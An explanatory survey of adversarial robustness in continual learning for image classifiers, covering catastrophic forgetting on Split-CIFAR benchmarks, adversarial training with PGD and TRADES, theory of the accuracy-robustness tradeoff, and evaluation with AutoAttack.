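# Clean accuracy and adversarial robustness in continual learning

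## Continual learning and adversarial training

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks without access to most or all of the data from earlier tasks. Adversarial training means training a model on inputs that an algorithm has altered slightly, within a set limit, to make the model fail. A continual learner tends to lose accuracy on early tasks as it learns later ones, and an adversarially trained image classifier usually gets fewer unaltered images right than one trained in the normal way. A classifier that must keep learning new classes and withstand tampering needs both methods, and since about 2020 researchers have studied how combining them affects its accuracy. Most of their experiments use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small colour photographs.

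### From the first pair of classes to the fifth

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks, with 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images per class. Split-CIFAR-10 divides these into five tasks of two classes each. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, with 500 training images and 100 test images per class. Split-CIFAR-100 usually divides these into ten tasks of ten classes each, but some researchers use five tasks of twenty, so two results reported on "CIFAR-100" may come from different task splits.

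Suppose the first task is to distinguish aeroplanes from cars. A network (in most of this work a ResNet-18, a convolutional network of modest size) trains on these 10,000 images until it separates the two classes almost without error. Those images then become unavailable, and the network trains on a second pair of classes, say birds and cats. The objective now includes only the loss on birds and cats, so training makes parameter changes that reduce this loss even if they make the network worse at distinguishing aeroplanes from cars.

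The output layer is affected most directly. The network gives every class a raw score, its logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, falls as the probability of the correct class rises. During the second task the correct class is never an aeroplane or a car, so training pushes those two logits down. Training on the third, fourth and fifth pairs likewise pushes down the logits of all earlier classes.

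In *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner*, Mi, Tang and colleagues trained a network on the five pairs in turn, using ordinary gradient descent and no protection against forgetting. Its final accuracy averaged 19.66% across the five tasks. A model that got the last pair right and everything else wrong would score 20%. Forgetting, the drop from an earlier task's best accuracy to its accuracy at the end of the sequence, averaged 96.39 percentage points. Joint training, in which the network trains on all ten classes at once, reached 91.81% accuracy.

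Network size does not explain the gap between 19.66% and 91.81%, since both runs used the same kind of network. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, make the same point about neural networks in general: a network that forgets one task while training on another can learn both if the training data alternate between them. They also recount that in 1986 Hinton and colleagues expected the many small parameter updates for a new task to mostly cancel out in their effect on the old one. Experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and by Ratcliff in 1990 showed otherwise, and McCloskey and Cohen called the forgetting "catastrophic" because it was so much worse than in people.

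### With and without the task label

The figure of 19.66% assumes that nobody tells the model which pair a test image belongs to. This is the class-incremental setting: at test time the model must choose among all classes seen so far. In the task-incremental setting the model also receives the number of the task and chooses only among that task's classes. If $h_i(x)$ is the logit of class $i$ for image $x$, and $C_t$ is the set of classes in task $t$, the two predictions after $T$ tasks are

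$$\hat y_{\text{task}}=\arg\max_{i\in C_t}h_i(x),\qquad \hat y_{\text{class}}=\arg\max_{i\in C_1\cup\dots\cup C_T}h_i(x).$$

Given a photograph of a cat, a model in the task-incremental setting only has to choose between "bird" and "cat", so random guessing is right half the time. In the class-incremental setting, it has to choose among ten classes, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing to 10%.

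The unprotected training run of Mi and colleagues ended at 66.84% under task-incremental scoring, compared with 19.66% under class-incremental scoring. This is probably because the model can still partly rank the two classes of an old task correctly after both score below the newest classes, which the task label excludes from the comparison. Under joint training, the label raised accuracy by only about six points, from 91.81% to 98.17%. Most of the extra difficulty of the class-incremental setting therefore comes from learning the pairs of classes at different times.

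Van de Ven and colleagues explain the difficulty by splitting the class-incremental problem into solving each task and inferring which task an image comes from. Inferring the task is often harder, because the model has to separate classes that never appeared together in training. If the task label is supplied, a designer could train a separate network for each task and avoid forgetting entirely. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019), which set out these definitions, therefore ranks the task-incremental setting as the easiest. Task-incremental accuracies cannot be compared with class-incremental ones.

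### Holding on to old classes

Work on robustness mostly uses replay, distillation or weight protection to reduce forgetting. Replay keeps a small set of earlier images, called the replay memory, and mixes them into later training. Distillation keeps a copy of the model from before the new task and penalises the current model when its outputs differ from the copy's. Weight protection penalises changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. A common penalty is $\tfrac12(\theta-\theta^*)^\top\Sigma(\theta-\theta^*)$, where $\theta$ is the current parameters, $\theta^*$ is their values at the end of the previous task and $\Sigma$ is an estimate of their importance.

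Five standard learners appear again and again:

- ER (experience replay) applies the ordinary classification loss to new and stored images together.
- DER (dark experience replay) stores images along with the logits the model gave them at the time, and later training pulls the current logits back towards the stored ones. DER++ uses the stored labels as well.
- iCaRL stores images that lie close to the average of their class in the network's feature space, adds a distillation loss, and assigns a test image to the class with the nearest average.
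- LwF (learning without forgetting) stores no old images and distils on the images of the new task.
- EWC (elastic weight consolidation) is weight protection with importance taken from the Fisher information, which estimates how much a small change to a parameter would alter the loss.

In *Catastrophic Learning* (2026), the abbreviation DER instead stands for "dynamically expandable representation", an unrelated method that adds a new feature extractor at every step.

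Even a little replay helps. With 200 stored images, ER raised the class-incremental accuracy in the experiments of Mi and colleagues from 19.66% to 48.80%. Protection has a cost of its own, though, and averages hide it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Queried Unlabeled Data Improves and Robustifies Class-Incremental Learning*, published final clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images classified correctly, pair by pair on CIFAR-10:

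| Method | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LwF, multi-class version, no stored images | 28.30% | 58.10% | 50.20% | 46.00% | 60.25% | 48.57% |
| iCaRL, 100 stored images per class | 76.45% | 79.00% | 75.70% | 50.85% | 35.55% | 63.51% |
| Joint training | 95.75% | 95.75% | 91.60% | 89.10% | 92.30% | 92.90% |

LwF did worst on the oldest pair of classes, as expected. iCaRL did worst on the newest pair. It correctly classified about three quarters of the examples from the first three pairs, but barely a third of those from the fifth. Researchers call this trade-off the stability–plasticity dilemma. A method that preserves old knowledge well often learns new classes badly, so low forgetting alone doesn't show that a method learns well.

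### Adversarial examples and the min-max problem

An adversarial example is an input that looks almost the same as an ordinary one but that the model gets wrong. The definition needs a limit on the change, because without one an attacker could replace the whole image. Most of the CIFAR work lets each pixel value change by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, or 8/255 when the values are scaled to run from 0 to 1. The perturbation $\delta$ must therefore satisfy $\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon=8/255$. This norm is the size of the largest change to any single pixel value, so an attacker may alter every value in the image, each by up to about 3% of its range.

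Robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly under attack, depends on what the attacker knows as much as on the limit. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute how the loss responds to each pixel, while a black-box attacker lacks that access. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that classified 87.3% of ordinary test images correctly. A white-box attack of seven gradient steps cut this to 50.0%. When the same attack was computed on an independently trained copy, accuracy was 64.2%, and when it was computed on a copy trained only on ordinary images, accuracy was 86.0%, almost no loss. Later defences have improved on these figures, but the spread between them shows why robust accuracy means little unless the attacker's access is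 stated.

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model, $L$ is its loss, and the average runs over images $x$ with labels $y$ from the data $D$. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change to each image that most raises the current model's loss. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the parameters so that the loss is low even on those worst-case images. In practice, the two alternate. For each batch, projected gradient descent (PGD) perturbs the pixels over several gradient steps, and then one gradient step updates the parameters using the perturbed images in place of the originals.

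If the exact inner maximum is small for an image, no perturbation within the limit can fool the model on that image. No efficient method finds the exact maximum, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that attacks using only gradients will not do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist. For the outer step, Danskin's theorem justifies taking the gradient at the worst-case image when the loss is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

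### The TRADES loss

The min-max objective trains only on perturbed images. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a loss called TRADES that gives clean images a term of their own:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{Div}\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

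CE is the cross-entropy on the clean image. Div measures how much the model's output for the perturbed image differs from its output for the clean one, usually as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Div does not use the label, so it is small when the model gives the same answer before and after the attack, even if that answer is wrong. The cross-entropy term trains the model to predict the correct label.

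The weight $\beta$, which Zhang and colleagues write as $1/\lambda$, sets how much the second aim counts relative to the first. They varied it for a ResNet-18 trained on the whole of CIFAR-10 and attacked the resulting models with 20-step PGD at a limit of 0.031, about 8/255. At a weight of 0.1 the model had 91.31% clean accuracy and 26.53% robust accuracy. At 1 it had 87.01% and 44.68%, and at 5 it had 81.72% and 50.64%. The tradeoff worsened as the weight increased. Going from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by about 4 points and raised robust accuracy by about 18, while going from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by about 5 points and raised robust accuracy by about 6.

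### Both at once

Ordinary continual learners have practically no resistance to adversarial attack. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023), iCaRL trained in the usual way on Split-CIFAR-10 reached 67.17% clean accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 1.00% under a PGD attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and to 0% under AutoAttack, a stronger fixed set of four attacks.

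The obvious repair is to keep the min-max loss and change the data it runs over. With $D_t$ for the images of the current task and $M$ for the replay memory, the objective during task $t$ becomes

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_t\cup M}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

While the model trains on the third pair of classes in Split-CIFAR-10, each batch contains many images from that pair and a few from the first two pairs. PGD perturbs all of them against the current model, and a gradient step then updates the parameters using the perturbed images. Adversarial ER stores unperturbed images in memory and computes new perturbations each time it uses them.

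For learners that use distillation, adversarial training involves an additional choice, since the distillation term can use either clean or perturbed images. *Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2025) defines adversarial versions of the standard learners. In its versions of LwF and iCaRL, the classification term uses perturbed images and the distillation term uses clean ones. Bai and colleagues also started from iCaRL but used perturbed images in both terms. "iCaRL with adversarial training" therefore refers to two different objectives, which could alone explain a difference between their published accuracies. EWC does not require this choice because its penalty involves only the parameters.

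A model trained in this way can lose clean accuracy for two reasons. Adversarial training can lower clean accuracy in exchange for robustness, even when a model has all ten classes from the start, as the TRADES figures show. Learning new classes can also lower accuracy on old ones, even without an attacker, as the fall to 19.66% shows. When an adversarially trained continual learner ends with poor clean accuracy, the cause may be a loss on every class from adversarial training, forgetting of the early classes, or both. Comparing clean accuracy on each task just after training on it with clean accuracy on the same task at the end of the sequence helps to separate the two.

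### Names and early history

Chen and colleagues called the combined problem "robustness-aware" class-incremental learning. They described a "catastrophic forgetting of robustness", in which a model made robust on a new task loses robustness on earlier ones. To counter this, they used unlabelled images from outside the benchmark. They presented the study as the first of its kind. It appeared in 2022, but they date most of the experiments to spring 2020.

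A year later, Bai and colleagues made the same claim to be first, under the name "robust continual learning". Their method blends old and new images near the boundary between classes. Their own references weaken the claim, since they cite a 2020 attack on continual learners by Guo and colleagues and 2022 work in which Chou and colleagues had already combined adversarial training with continual learning. Mi and colleagues credit Chen's group with the first attempt to preserve robustness in a continual learner.

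Cho and colleagues introduced the label "Adversarially Robust Class Incremental Learning" (ARCIL) and claimed only the first comprehensive study of baselines, challenges and solutions. The field has not settled on one name, so a search for any single name will miss much of the literature. Perturbations also have uses beyond defence. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) uses them as a signal to steer continual learning itself, and reports that in most cases its additions improved robustness while standard performance held steady or rose.

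## Why adversarial training costs clean accuracy

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy even when a network has every class and every image from the start, so a continual learner takes on this loss before it forgets anything. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, measured it on the whole of CIFAR-10 with PGD at three perturbation limits:

| Perturbation limit in training and testing | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
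|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 92.20% | – |
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% |

In adversarial training at 8/255, leaving half of each batch unperturbed raised clean accuracy to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.56%. Some researchers attribute the loss of clean accuracy to the classification problem itself, in which case no method could remove it, while others attribute it to how networks learn from a limited number of images.

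### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues built a small model in which the loss is unavoidable. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, and each input has $d+1$ features:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y&\text{with probability }p\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,1).$$

The first feature is reliable and the others are weak. With $p=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. To maximize clean accuracy, a classifier should therefore use the average, which is almost five points more accurate than the reliable feature.

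An attacker who can change every feature by up to $2\eta=0.06$ can subtract $0.06y$ from each weak feature. This moves the mean of their average to $-0.03y$, and the classifier is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The reliable feature is either $+1$ or $-1$, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature has clean and robust accuracy of 95%.

The theorem covers every possible classifier for this model. If clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$ and the perturbation limit is at least $2\eta$, then

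$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

With $p=0.95$ the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. The reliable feature is wrong in 5% of cases. A classifier that errs on only 1% of all cases must get at least four fifths of that 5% right, so it must follow the weak features there, even though they contradict the reliable one. The attack creates the same contradiction in the other 95% of cases by making the weak features point to the wrong class. The classifier again follows them at least four fifths of the time, so it classifies at most a fifth of that 95% correctly, which is 19% of all cases. If some of its clean errors fall outside the original 5%, the limit is lower.

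A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can reach at most 76% robust accuracy, while one with 95% clean accuracy can reach 95%, and using only the reliable feature achieves this. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that adversarial training of a linear classifier on this data puts all the weight on the reliable feature. The drop in clean accuracy from above 99% to 95% is therefore part of the correct solution to the robust problem. More data would not prevent it, because the theorem holds even with full knowledge of the distribution.

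Tsipras and colleagues looked for this model's pattern in real images by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Normal training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. So the mechanism operates on some real images, but this is little evidence of how much of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10's photographs it explains.

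### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang and colleagues derived the TRADES loss from a split of the robust error, the share of images that a classifier gets wrong under attack:

$$\mathcal R_{\text{rob}}=\mathcal R_{\text{nat}}+\mathcal R_{\text{bdy}} .$$

The natural error $\mathcal R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of unmodified images that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error $\mathcal R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share that it gets right but that an attacker can push across its decision boundary without exceeding the perturbation limit.

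In their ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10, raising the TRADES weight from 0.1 to 5 cut the boundary error from 64.78% to 31.08% but raised the natural error from 8.69% to 18.28%. (The boundary errors are minimum values, since PGD can miss a successful perturbation.)

The equation holds for any classifier, so it does not prove that one error must rise when the other falls. Zhang and colleagues give an example where this does happen. Inputs lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the correct label switches after every interval of length $\varepsilon$. The classifier with no natural error has a robust error of 100%, because a perturbation can move any point into the other class. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust error of 50%, which is the best possible. The conflict arises because the classes touch. If they were further apart, a decision boundary could run through the gap and stay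 far enough from both.

### How far apart the classes lie

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real image classes have such a gap. They call data $r$-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, measured here by the largest difference in any pixel value. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the smallest distance between images of different classes was 0.212, and the smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class was 0.220. The first figure is about 54 on the 0 to 255 scale, where perturbations of 8 could make two images identical only if they started within 16 of each other. Yang and colleagues found similar gaps in three other image datasets, which did not include CIFAR-100.

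If images from different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier provably exists. It measures the distance from an image to the nearest member of each class and picks the closest class. An image from class $y$ is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other. After a perturbation smaller than $r$, it is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from the others, so the prediction stays the same. On CIFAR-10, this classifier would be robust to perturbations up to about 27/255.

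The proof uses the distance to everything a class could contain, but a training set holds only a sample of that. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not prove that the whole distribution is separated, though they consider close pairs too rare to matter on the test sets. They also respond to Tsipras and colleagues, pointing out that the weak features in that model follow normal distributions, which extend without limit, so its two classes overlap, unlike the image classes they measured. They conclude that the tradeoff is not intrinsic to image classification.

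That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a gap between sampled images does not rule out a conflict between accuracy and robustness in the distribution they came from. A sample from the model of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same distance test. With 10,000 weak features, any two of 50,000 draws will almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one feature, far above the 0.12 that the test requires for an attacker with a limit of 0.06. Yet no classifier for that model is both 99% accurate and robust. The test is lenient because it measures distance by the largest difference over thousands of values.

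Even when a robust classifier exists, it may be impossible to learn. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) presents a "No Free Robustness" theorem about a family of data distributions. Every distribution in the family has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and an algorithm can learn a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy from a sample. But any learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy over the family.

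The experiments of Yang and colleagues are stronger evidence that training causes the loss of clean accuracy. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.84% of its clean training images and about 93% of them under a ten-step PGD attack, so it was large enough to be both accurate and robust on images it had seen. On test images, clean accuracy fell to 83.51% and robust accuracy to 43.51%. A normally trained network's clean accuracy dropped much less, from 100% on training images to 93.81% on test images. Adding dropout to reduce overfitting raised the adversarially trained network's clean test accuracy to 85.20% and left its robust accuracy nearly unchanged at 43.07%. Better generalisation recovered some of the lost clean accuracy, but most of the loss remained.

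### Why robustness needs more data

If the trouble lies in generalisation, the number of training images should matter. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) calculated how much it matters in a simple case in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. The points in each class are normally distributed in $d$ dimensions, around a centre $\theta^*$ for one class and $-\theta^*$ for the other. Each centre is at distance $\sqrt d$ from the origin, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of order $d^{1/4}$.

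In this model, a single labelled example is enough to build a linear classifier with at most 1% error on clean data. Robust accuracy requires more examples. With a perturbation limit $\varepsilon$ up to 1/4, on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples are enough, and no algorithm can succeed with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the number required grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, $d$.

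The gap comes from how noise adds up. A classifier built from one example uses that example as its weights, which are mostly noise. On a clean input, the noise contributions from thousands of coordinates have random signs and largely cancel. An attacker can choose the sign of the perturbation in each coordinate so that all the contributions add up. This shifts the classifier's output by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, which exceeds the signal once $\varepsilon$ is larger than about $d^{-1/4}$. Averaging over $n$ examples shrinks the noise in every weight by a factor of $\sqrt n$, leaving the attacker less noise to exploit.

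With enough data, a classifier in this model can be both accurate and robust, unlike in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. The two results are compatible because they assume different distributions. Schmidt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment resembles their model in one respect. An adversarially trained network fitted the training set almost completely even under attack, but on the test set its robust accuracy was only 47%, compared with a clean accuracy of about 87%. Their theorem concerns robust accuracy, so it explains a loss of clean accuracy only indirectly, through the network's need to fit the region around each image from too few examples.

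Some of the extra data does not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, divide the robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part. Stability means the prediction stays the same under perturbation, so a learner can train for it on any image, labelled or not. They report that this approach improves robustness on CIFAR-10.

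More training data can widen the gap in clean accuracy between a standard model and a robust one. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) discusses a proof of this, and Tsipras and colleagues saw something similar in practice. With few training samples, adversarial training could improve clean accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits, but it fell behind standard training as the number of samples grew. Both models may still gain from the added data, with the standard one gaining faster.

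### What synthetic images have bought

On CIFAR-10, the largest known gains have come from very large amounts of extra data. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, ranks defences mainly by AutoAttack and restricts entries whose design makes gradient-based attacks harder rather than making the model more robust. The top model has 93.27% clean accuracy and 71.07% robust accuracy in a copy of the CIFAR-10 ranking from around 2024, which appears in *Initial Query*, a page on security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website. It trained on the real images plus 50 million synthetic ones, a thousand times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. Later entries may have overtaken it.

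Network size accounts for part of that result, since the leading models are several times larger than those in most experiments. *Exploring the Forgetting in Adversarial Training* (Wang and Ding, 2025) compares methods on one architecture, WideResNet-34-10, a wider and deeper relative of ResNet-18. TRADES without extra images reached 84.65% clean accuracy and 53.00% under AutoAttack. A 2023 method with one million generated images reached 91.18% clean accuracy and 63.31% under AutoAttack. The training recipes also differed, so the images may not explain all of the improvement. For CIFAR-100, the highest AutoAttack accuracy in the comparison is 32.06%, with 62.41% clean accuracy, also using one million generated images.

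These results limit how much of the loss in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 can be inherent. Networks trained against perturbations of 8/255 now exceed 93% clean accuracy, so the 12.6-point loss that Tsipras and colleagues measured came mostly from the data and methods of 2018. The remaining gap between 93% clean accuracy and 71% robust accuracy might close with even more data, or some of it might reflect the kind of conflict between accuracy and robustness found in their model.

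### Forgetting inside adversarial training

Wang and Ding offer a different explanation that borrows from continual learning. PGD computes its perturbations against the current model, so the perturbed images change whenever the parameters do. The network trains on different adversarial examples at epoch 100 than at epoch 10, and it never returns to the old ones. Wang and Ding treat this as a sequence of tasks and ask whether the network forgets the earlier ones.

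They divided training into five stages, saved the adversarial examples that the network classified correctly in each stage, and tested the finished network on all of them. On average, it classified 89.97% correctly on CIFAR-10 and 86.51% on CIFAR-100. Since every set started at 100%, some decline was to be expected from ordinary fluctuation alone. If age caused the decline, accuracy should have been lowest on the oldest examples. On CIFAR-10 the difference was small, with 88.36% accuracy on examples from the first stage and 90.21% on those from the last. On CIFAR-100 it was larger, at 77.74% against 89.35%. The experiment measures forgetting of adversarial examples, so it is only indirect evidence about the loss of clean accuracy.

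Their remedy, Adaptive Multi-teachers Self-distillation (AMS), saves a copy of the network every 20 epochs and uses the copies as teachers. With $x'$ for the current adversarial example and $h_{\theta_j}$ for the saved copies, the loss is

$$L=L_{\text{adv}}+\frac{\lambda}{\sum_j w_j}\sum_j w_j\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(h_{\theta_j}(x')\,\|\,h_\theta(x')\big).$$

The second term pulls the current outputs towards the copies' outputs. Adversarially trained networks make many mistakes, so each copy is weighted by $w_j$, the probability it gives to the correct class. A copy that misclassifies the image therefore has little influence.

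| Method (WideResNet-34-10) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 84.65% | 53.00% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES with AMS | 85.37% | 54.31% |
| CIFAR-10, method with 1M generated images | 91.18% | 63.31% |
| CIFAR-10, the same with AMS | 90.79% | 63.97% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 60.22% | 26.90% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES with AMS | 62.56% | 28.25% |

Without extra images, AMS improved both clean and robust accuracy. With a million generated images, it slightly lowered clean accuracy. Forgetting of this kind can therefore explain only a small part of the clean loss, and enough extra data seems to remove the problem that AMS corrects. Averaging the network's parameters during training, which is simpler and needs no teachers, gave about half of AMS's gain in clean accuracy on CIFAR-100.

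### Starting from a normally trained network

Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff*, apply the same idea to clean images. They regard normal training as the first task and adversarial training as the second, and try to stop the network from forgetting the first. Their method, ARREST, has three parts:

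- Adversarial fine-tuning starts from a normally trained network instead of random parameters.
- A distillation term penalises the distance between the network's internal representation of the perturbed image and the original network's representation of the clean one.
- Noisy replay watches how far the representation of each clean image has drifted. Past a threshold, the network trains on that image with random noise instead of an adversarial perturbation.

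Replaying the clean image itself kept clean accuracy high but did not improve robustness. Random noise within the same limit worked better, probably because noisy images lie between clean and adversarial ones. Suzuki and colleagues tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.37% | 0% |
| Adversarial, from scratch | 87.14% | 44.04% |
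| Fine-tuning only | 87.54% | 48.74% |
| Fine-tuning and distillation | 88.52% | 50.20% |
| Fine-tuning and noisy replay | 88.94% | 48.63% |
| ARREST, all three parts | 90.24% | 50.20% |

ARREST reduced the loss of clean accuracy from 8.2 points to 5.1. Fine-tuning alone ended within half a point of the clean accuracy from training from scratch, so a good starting point did little by itself. The improvement required keeping the network near its original representations throughout training, which fits the comparison with forgetting.

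Some of the gain in clean accuracy comes with a loss of robustness. LBGAT, an earlier method that also takes guidance from a normally trained network, had 88.22% clean accuracy and 52.18% accuracy under AutoAttack in the same comparison. ARREST's clean accuracy was 2.02 points higher, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.98 points lower. On CIFAR-100, ARREST reached 73.05% clean accuracy, up from 59.59% with ordinary adversarial training, and 24.32% under AutoAttack. LAS-AT, a competing method, reached 61.80% and 29.03%. Extra training images improved both of ARREST's results on CIFAR-10, to 93.17% and 55.73%.

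### What a continual learner has to work with

A continual learner cannot use most of these remedies as they stand. Robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning, but in the last task of Split-CIFAR-10, a replay memory of 200 images holds only about 25 for each of the eight old classes, compared with 5,000 in joint training. ARREST requires a network already trained normally on every class and the images needed to compare representations, but a continual learner has neither when the next pair of classes arrives.

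## Measuring robustness in a sequence of tasks

Robust accuracy is the share of test images on which a particular attack fails. It is an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed on some of those images. In continual learning, the average over tasks can also hide forgetting, because a model that is mediocre on every class can score the same as one that is accurate only on the newest classes.

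### PGD step by step

PGD starts from a test image that the model classifies correctly. If one pixel value in the image is 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 and the perturbation limit is 8, PGD can change that value to anything from 92 to 108. The attack begins at a random point in that range, such as 105, and chooses a starting point in the same way for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image.

The attack then computes the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the image. For each pixel value, the sign of the gradient tells whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. PGD ignores the size of the gradient and moves every value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss. If the example pixel should get brighter, it goes from 105 to 107, and after the next step to 109. That is outside the limit, so the attack sets it back to 108. This last operation is the projection, which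 also keeps every value between 0 and 255. The attack then computes a new gradient at the changed image and repeats the procedure. In symbols,

$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi\Big(x^{(k)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{(k)}),y)\big)\Big),\qquad \alpha=2/255,$$

where $\Pi$ is the projection and $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ steps. Cho and colleagues take ten such steps for each training image and 20 for each test image. A pixel value needs eight steps to cross its whole range, so 20 steps leave room for some changes of direction.

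In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, the loss rose quickly and levelled off after a few PGD steps, so a run of 1,000 steps may be hardly stronger than one of 20.

### AutoAttack's four attacks

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its cross-entropy loss. Their Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts the step size as it runs. It starts with steps of twice the perturbation limit to search widely, and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and continues from the best image found so far. It also halves the step size if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was not changed at that check. The user chooses only the number of steps.

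The trouble with cross-entropy shows in its gradient. With $z_i$ for the logit of class $i$ and $p_i$ for its probability,

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}=(p_y-1)\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\nabla_x z_i .$$

If the model is almost certain of the correct class, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so every term in the gradient is close to zero. A computer may then round the gradient to exactly zero, which leaves PGD without a direction to move in. Multiplying all logits by 1,000 has this effect on any model without changing its predictions. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence, where the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. PGD was ineffective against that model until they divided its logits by a constant.

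They proposed a loss that such scaling cannot affect, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 10 and the next two classes have 8 and 5, the loss is $-2/5$, and it stays at $-2/5$ if all three logits grow a thousandfold. It becomes positive when a wrong class takes the lead. A targeted version pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class.

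AutoAttack combines APGD with two older attacks:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss runs once for 100 steps.
- APGD on the targeted DLR loss tries nine different wrong classes.
- FAB (fast adaptive boundary) looks for the smallest change that carries the image over a decision boundary, also with nine target classes.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries to the model.

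An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Suppose one attack fools a model on images 1 to 50 of a hundred and another fools it on images 31 to 80. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but only 20 images survive both. Attacks that work in different ways tend to succeed on different images, so combining them gives a lower robust accuracy than any one attack does, and one closer to the true value.

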